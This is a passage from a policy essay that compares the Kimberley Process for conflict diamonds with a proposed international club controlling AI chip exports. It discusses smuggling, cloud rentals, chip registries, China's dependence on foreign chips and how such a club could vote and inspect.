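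CSIS (2025), another Washington research group, points out that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan hold important parts of the supply chain, so the United States does not control every bottleneck. This group is still much smaller than the dozens of governments that negotiated the Kimberley scheme, but small groups quarrel too. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the chip controls with CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its members agreed about the threat but mistrusted one another, and some of their companies cheated. In the 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union equipment that helped make its submarines quieter.

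The bigger gap is that chips can be used remotely. A diamond has to cross a border to reach a buyer abroad, so the Kimberley scheme could rely on customs officers. But a developer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it. According to the US government, the Chinese company Moonshot bought some advanced systems and also rented time on foreign ones (Ferreira 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). A closed trading rule that covered only sales would have stopped the purchases but not the rentals.

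*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, but only one restricts outsiders' access to cloud computing. The American rule of November 2026 is stricter about such access than most of these proposals.

Renting does give regulators one advantage, because a cloud company can cut off a customer the day it discovers the deception, whereas UNITA's buyers could keep a smuggled stone for good. A club that bound cloud companies as well as exporters could therefore withdraw computing power after a violation, though it could not take back a model the customer had already trained.

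### Telling chips apart

A rough diamond is easy to recognize, but it is very hard to tell where it came from. AI chips are easier to identify individually but harder to define as a category. A manufacturer can give each chip a serial number and a secret key, so one H100 need never be mistaken for another. But the MIRI draft acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced processors. Its limit of 16 H100s therefore applies to the combined computing power of linked chips. A customs officer would find that rule harder to apply than a ban on rough diamonds without a certificate, because a small shipment may be harmless alone but covered by the limit once the buyer connects it to other chips.

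Serial numbers are of little use if nobody records who has the chips. In December 2024, neither exporters nor American officials had a reliable way to know who had a chip after it was sold, according to CNAS (2024), the research group that published Grunewald and Fist's smuggling estimate. According to Ansari, the controls rely on officials being able to verify how a buyer uses a chip and detect its diversion through another country, but provide no means of doing either.

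Comparing two sets of records can show that chips are unaccounted for, just as it exposed the Central African Republic's missing diamonds. Epoch AI quotes press figures that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's own inspections found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since chips may be in storage or at another site. With a registry of serial numbers, inspectors could ask Megaspeed to produce particular chips, which nobody could do with 500,000 carats of diamonds.

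The diamond trade is now trying to close this gap. *Natural diamond firms turn to blockchain traceability amid lab-grown competition* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the Gemological Institute of America plans to buy a stake in Tracr, a digital platform for tracing where diamonds came from. Mining companies want to prove that their stones are natural, so they have a commercial motive to keep better records than the Kimberley scheme requires.

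Tracing has the same limit for diamonds and chips. A Kimberley certificate stops applying once a factory polishes the stone, and a chip registry would stop being useful once someone had trained a model and copied the file elsewhere, because the file carries no serial number from the chips that produced it.

### An industry that listens to Congress

Campaigners could threaten diamond companies because uneasy shoppers could buy something else. Nvidia's main customers for AI chips are cloud companies and AI developers, which need computing power and are unlikely to give it up over smuggling. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is therefore about a bill in Congress. Nvidia had opposed tracking with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The page responds that the bill explicitly forbids all three.

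Pressure from lawmakers seems to have some effect. Huang once told reporters in Taiwan there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. His admission to the Senate in December 2026 came three days after Nvidia announced its location requirement. The timing suggests that Nvidia wanted to show Congress it was acting, much as De Beers left Angola once it knew that UN investigators were coming. The timing doesn't prove this, because prosecutors and journalists were also pressing the company.

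The commercial incentives for stricter rules are weaker for AI chips than they were for diamonds. De Beers stood to save the money it spent buying up UNITA's stones. Nvidia, by contrast, earns revenue from any chips that customers later smuggle to China, so ending the smuggling would reduce its revenue unless other buyers were waiting for the same chips.

Manufacturers might still prefer an international rule to the likely alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that a common standard would suit them better than separate requirements in each market. Antwerp's dealers also preferred rules that bound their competitors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* further argues that adoption limits controls built into chips more than technology does. That is plausible for location checks, which Nvidia already uses, but too optimistic for secure counters, which nobody has built yet.

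### A large producer outside the club

Countries that stayed out of the Kimberley scheme had almost no lawful customers for their diamonds. But if China stayed out of a similar scheme for AI chips, the scheme would lack both a very large buyer and the most likely alternative supplier.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of how much China still depends on foreign chips. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. China had acquired about 1.2 million more by legal import or domestic production, of which some 220,000 came from legal imports of one Nvidia model, the H20. Foreign chips therefore supplied at least this share of China's computing power:

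(660,000 + 220,000) ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 47 percent

The smuggling estimate is very uncertain. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put the share anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Even at the low figure, China would gain a good deal from reliable legal access.

Exclusion is a weaker threat because China already faces it. China also restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, and according to Ferreira, Moonshot had to get around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. A government that gives up foreign chips to help its own manufacturers will not join a club just to keep buying them.

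China may also make better use of the technology it gets than the Soviet Union did. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the Soviet Union failed to absorb much of the technology it smuggled past CoCom, while Chinese firms are learning from banned technology and improving on it. If those firms start exporting competitive AI chips in large numbers, other countries outside the club will be able to buy from them, and the closed trading rule will put less pressure on those countries too.

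A government could join the Kimberley scheme by passing the required laws, but China cannot gain access to American chips by regulating AI well. To give China a reason to join a similar scheme, the United States would have to offer chips in return for verified AI rules, and Congress is currently moving away from such an offer.

Unstable American policy makes this harder. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls Washington's recent policy inconsistent and argues that allies need a stable position to follow. Diamond producers could plan around the closed trading rule because it stayed the same for years. An ally asked to give up Chinese customers would want similar assurance that the next US administration would not let American companies sell to those customers.

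### How long chips will matter

The importance of rough diamonds changed slowly enough for a scheme negotiated in 2002 to remain useful for two decades. Falling demand and laboratory-grown stones are only now weakening the trade it governs. AI changes much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and less than 50 cents in three years.

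That figure measures the price of using AI, so it does not translate directly into the number of chips needed to train a model. But CNAS argues that developers will also need fewer and less advanced chips to reach any particular dangerous ability, so controls meant to prevent it must cover more and more hardware. The diamond scheme did not have to keep widening its coverage in this way.

Chatham House goes further and denies that chips are a permanent bottleneck, pointing to the strong models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built with limited hardware. But it also accepts that export controls have restricted Chinese companies' computing power, and the most advanced systems keep needing more of it. According to the UN's advisers, the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months over the past decade. Chip controls can therefore still affect who builds the most powerful AI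 first after they have stopped keeping a given ability from others. A club might gain a few years, and its members would have to decide in advance how to use them.

### Is the Kimberley scheme a good model for anything?

People who know the scheme disagree about whether other industries should copy it. Wright, who negotiated for Britain, warned that it "cannot necessarily be transplanted successfully into other sectors". Wright thought the industry accepted government oversight only because people who intimately knew its secretive and peculiar business had designed the rules to fit it. The diamond market was also unusual because one company was strong enough to bring most of the others along. The border controls depended on some governments that were too weak to run them properly.

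Only some of these doubts count against a chip club. Nvidia's position resembles De Beers's, and the main chipmaking countries have far more capable customs services and courts than Angola had in 2003. But Wright's point about design does apply to chips. Designing rules to track them would require engineers who understand how data centres install, repair and replace them, just as designing the Kimberley certificate required a geologist who knew how dealers mixed parcels.

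The International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a Belgian research institute, and several partners, including the Civil Society Coalition and IMPACT (formerly Partnership Africa Canada), judge the scheme more harshly. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* argues that it hides problems more than it solves them. Governments issue the certificates and review one another, so they have a strong incentive to play down weaknesses. Reviews have become rarer and shallower, and reports stay confidential. Since 2003, the scheme has officially recognised conflict diamonds only in Côte d'Ivoire and the Central African Republic. Even in those cases, participants stopped only a handful of shipments, while hundreds of thousands of carats got through.

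IPIS and its partners prefer due diligence, in which companies must look for risks in their own supply chains, submit to independent audits and publish what they find. They also object that under a certificate system, a country with poor controls either keeps its access or loses it, so it has little incentive to improve gradually.

In *Indispensable integrity*, Ahmed bin Sulayem, who chaired the scheme in 2025, replies that critics blame it for failing at a job it was never given. He says its task was to stop diamonds from funding rebellions, and that conflict diamonds have fallen from between 4 and 15 percent of the market to less than 1 percent. He argues that due diligence can address wider abuses, in addition to a legal minimum that only states can enforce. He regards consensus, despite its drawbacks, as necessary to get 86 countries to accept the rules, and recommends the scheme as a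 model for minerals such as cobalt and lithium.

The fall to under 1 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended before the scheme began. Wright also acknowledges that the fighting may have stopped for other reasons. The figure counts only rebel diamonds, so it excludes Russian stones and those from fields seized by a government's soldiers. Bin Sulayem's argument about enforcement is stronger, because a company's promise to check its suppliers would not have let Belgian customs seize a parcel.

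He also argues that the narrow definition is a problem with the scheme's political mandate, not its structure. But the consensus rule keeps the mandate narrow, as the deadlock in Dubai under his own chairmanship showed. The dispute suggests that a chip club should use both approaches. Governments would control who may buy chips, manufacturers would audit where the chips went, and neither could suppress the other's findings.

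### What a chip club could do differently

A chip club could employ its own investigators instead of relying on members to review one another, as the Kimberley scheme does. It could give them a fixed budget, a standing right to inspect registered sites and a duty to publish their findings. They could show allegations to the accused before publication, as the UN monitors did. Including staff from countries on both sides of the rivalry would make the findings harder to dismiss. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests regional bodies, under organisations such as the African Union or ASEAN, so that rich countries would not do all the checking. This would help smaller countries trust the inspections, but it would not settle who inspects American and Chinese data centres.

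Investigators would also have to protect commercial and military secrets, which are far more sensitive in a data centre than in a diamond office. The UN's scientific advisers mention sealed meters that measure how much power chips use without revealing the calculations, and neutral data centres that rival governments build and guard together. A club could start by counting and locating chips, which discloses relatively little, and add checks on their use as the technology improves.

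Entry to the club is easier to control for chips than it was for diamonds, because very few countries make advanced chips, so few could supply smugglers from outside. An applicant that only wants to buy chips can wait until inspectors have tested its controls. A new member could also start with a limited number of chips and get more after each successful audit, which would answer IPIS's objection to all-or-nothing certificates. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes classifying buyers and deciding how many chips each may receive. However, if the waiting period is too long or the conditions look political, applicants may turn to Chinese suppliers.

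The club would need to update its definitions much more often than the diamond scheme does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an international council regularly revise the list of controlled chips, but the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate export controls by consensus, is a discouraging precedent. According to Wasil and colleagues, critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's lists. One solution is to make updates automatic unless members vote against them. For example, members might have to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the threshold halving every year unless they voted to stop it. After three years it would be 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A government that wanted to block the change would have to win a vote, whereas in the Kimberley scheme one objection is enough to keep a definition from 2002.

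Countries would have to be able to update their national rules without new legislation each time the agreement changes, as the EU does with its list of Kimberley participants. Otherwise, border checks would no longer match the agreement. The club should also define its purpose more broadly than its first target, which the Kimberley Process did not do.

Voting matters most when a member is the one under suspicion. Take a scheme with 60 participants, in which the accused is sure to object to a penalty and each of the other 59 has a 2 percent chance of objecting independently. Under full consensus the penalty can never pass. If the accused loses its vote, the chance that nobody else objects is still only:

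0.98⁵⁹ ≈ 0.30

So excluding the accused is not enough if even one other member might side with it. A rule requiring three quarters of the members would let the penalty pass almost every time. In a club of ten, excluding the accused would work much better, because the other nine would all agree about 83 percent of the time. These figures are probably too favourable, because real governments do not decide independently and an accused power would lobby its allies.

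A majority rule may also drive a powerful member out, as the Kimberley governments feared. The MIRI draft avoids this by having an executive council approve special inspections only by consensus, with the first two seats going to the United States and China. Either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The other could still use its own satellites and intelligence services, which the draft allows, but it would have no joint finding to show other countries. The New START nuclear treaty had a similar weakness. Its two-country commission also needed consensus and could not restore inspections after Russia halted them in 2022.

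Voting rules that work for 60 diamond-trading members cannot settle a dispute between the United States and China. The two would have to agree on penalties beforehand. For example, chip deliveries could stop automatically whenever a government refuses an inspection, and resume only when it lets investigators in. This would put real pressure on China as a buyer. The same penalty could affect the United States only if Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands were willing to withhold chips and chipmaking machines from the country they rely on for their defence.
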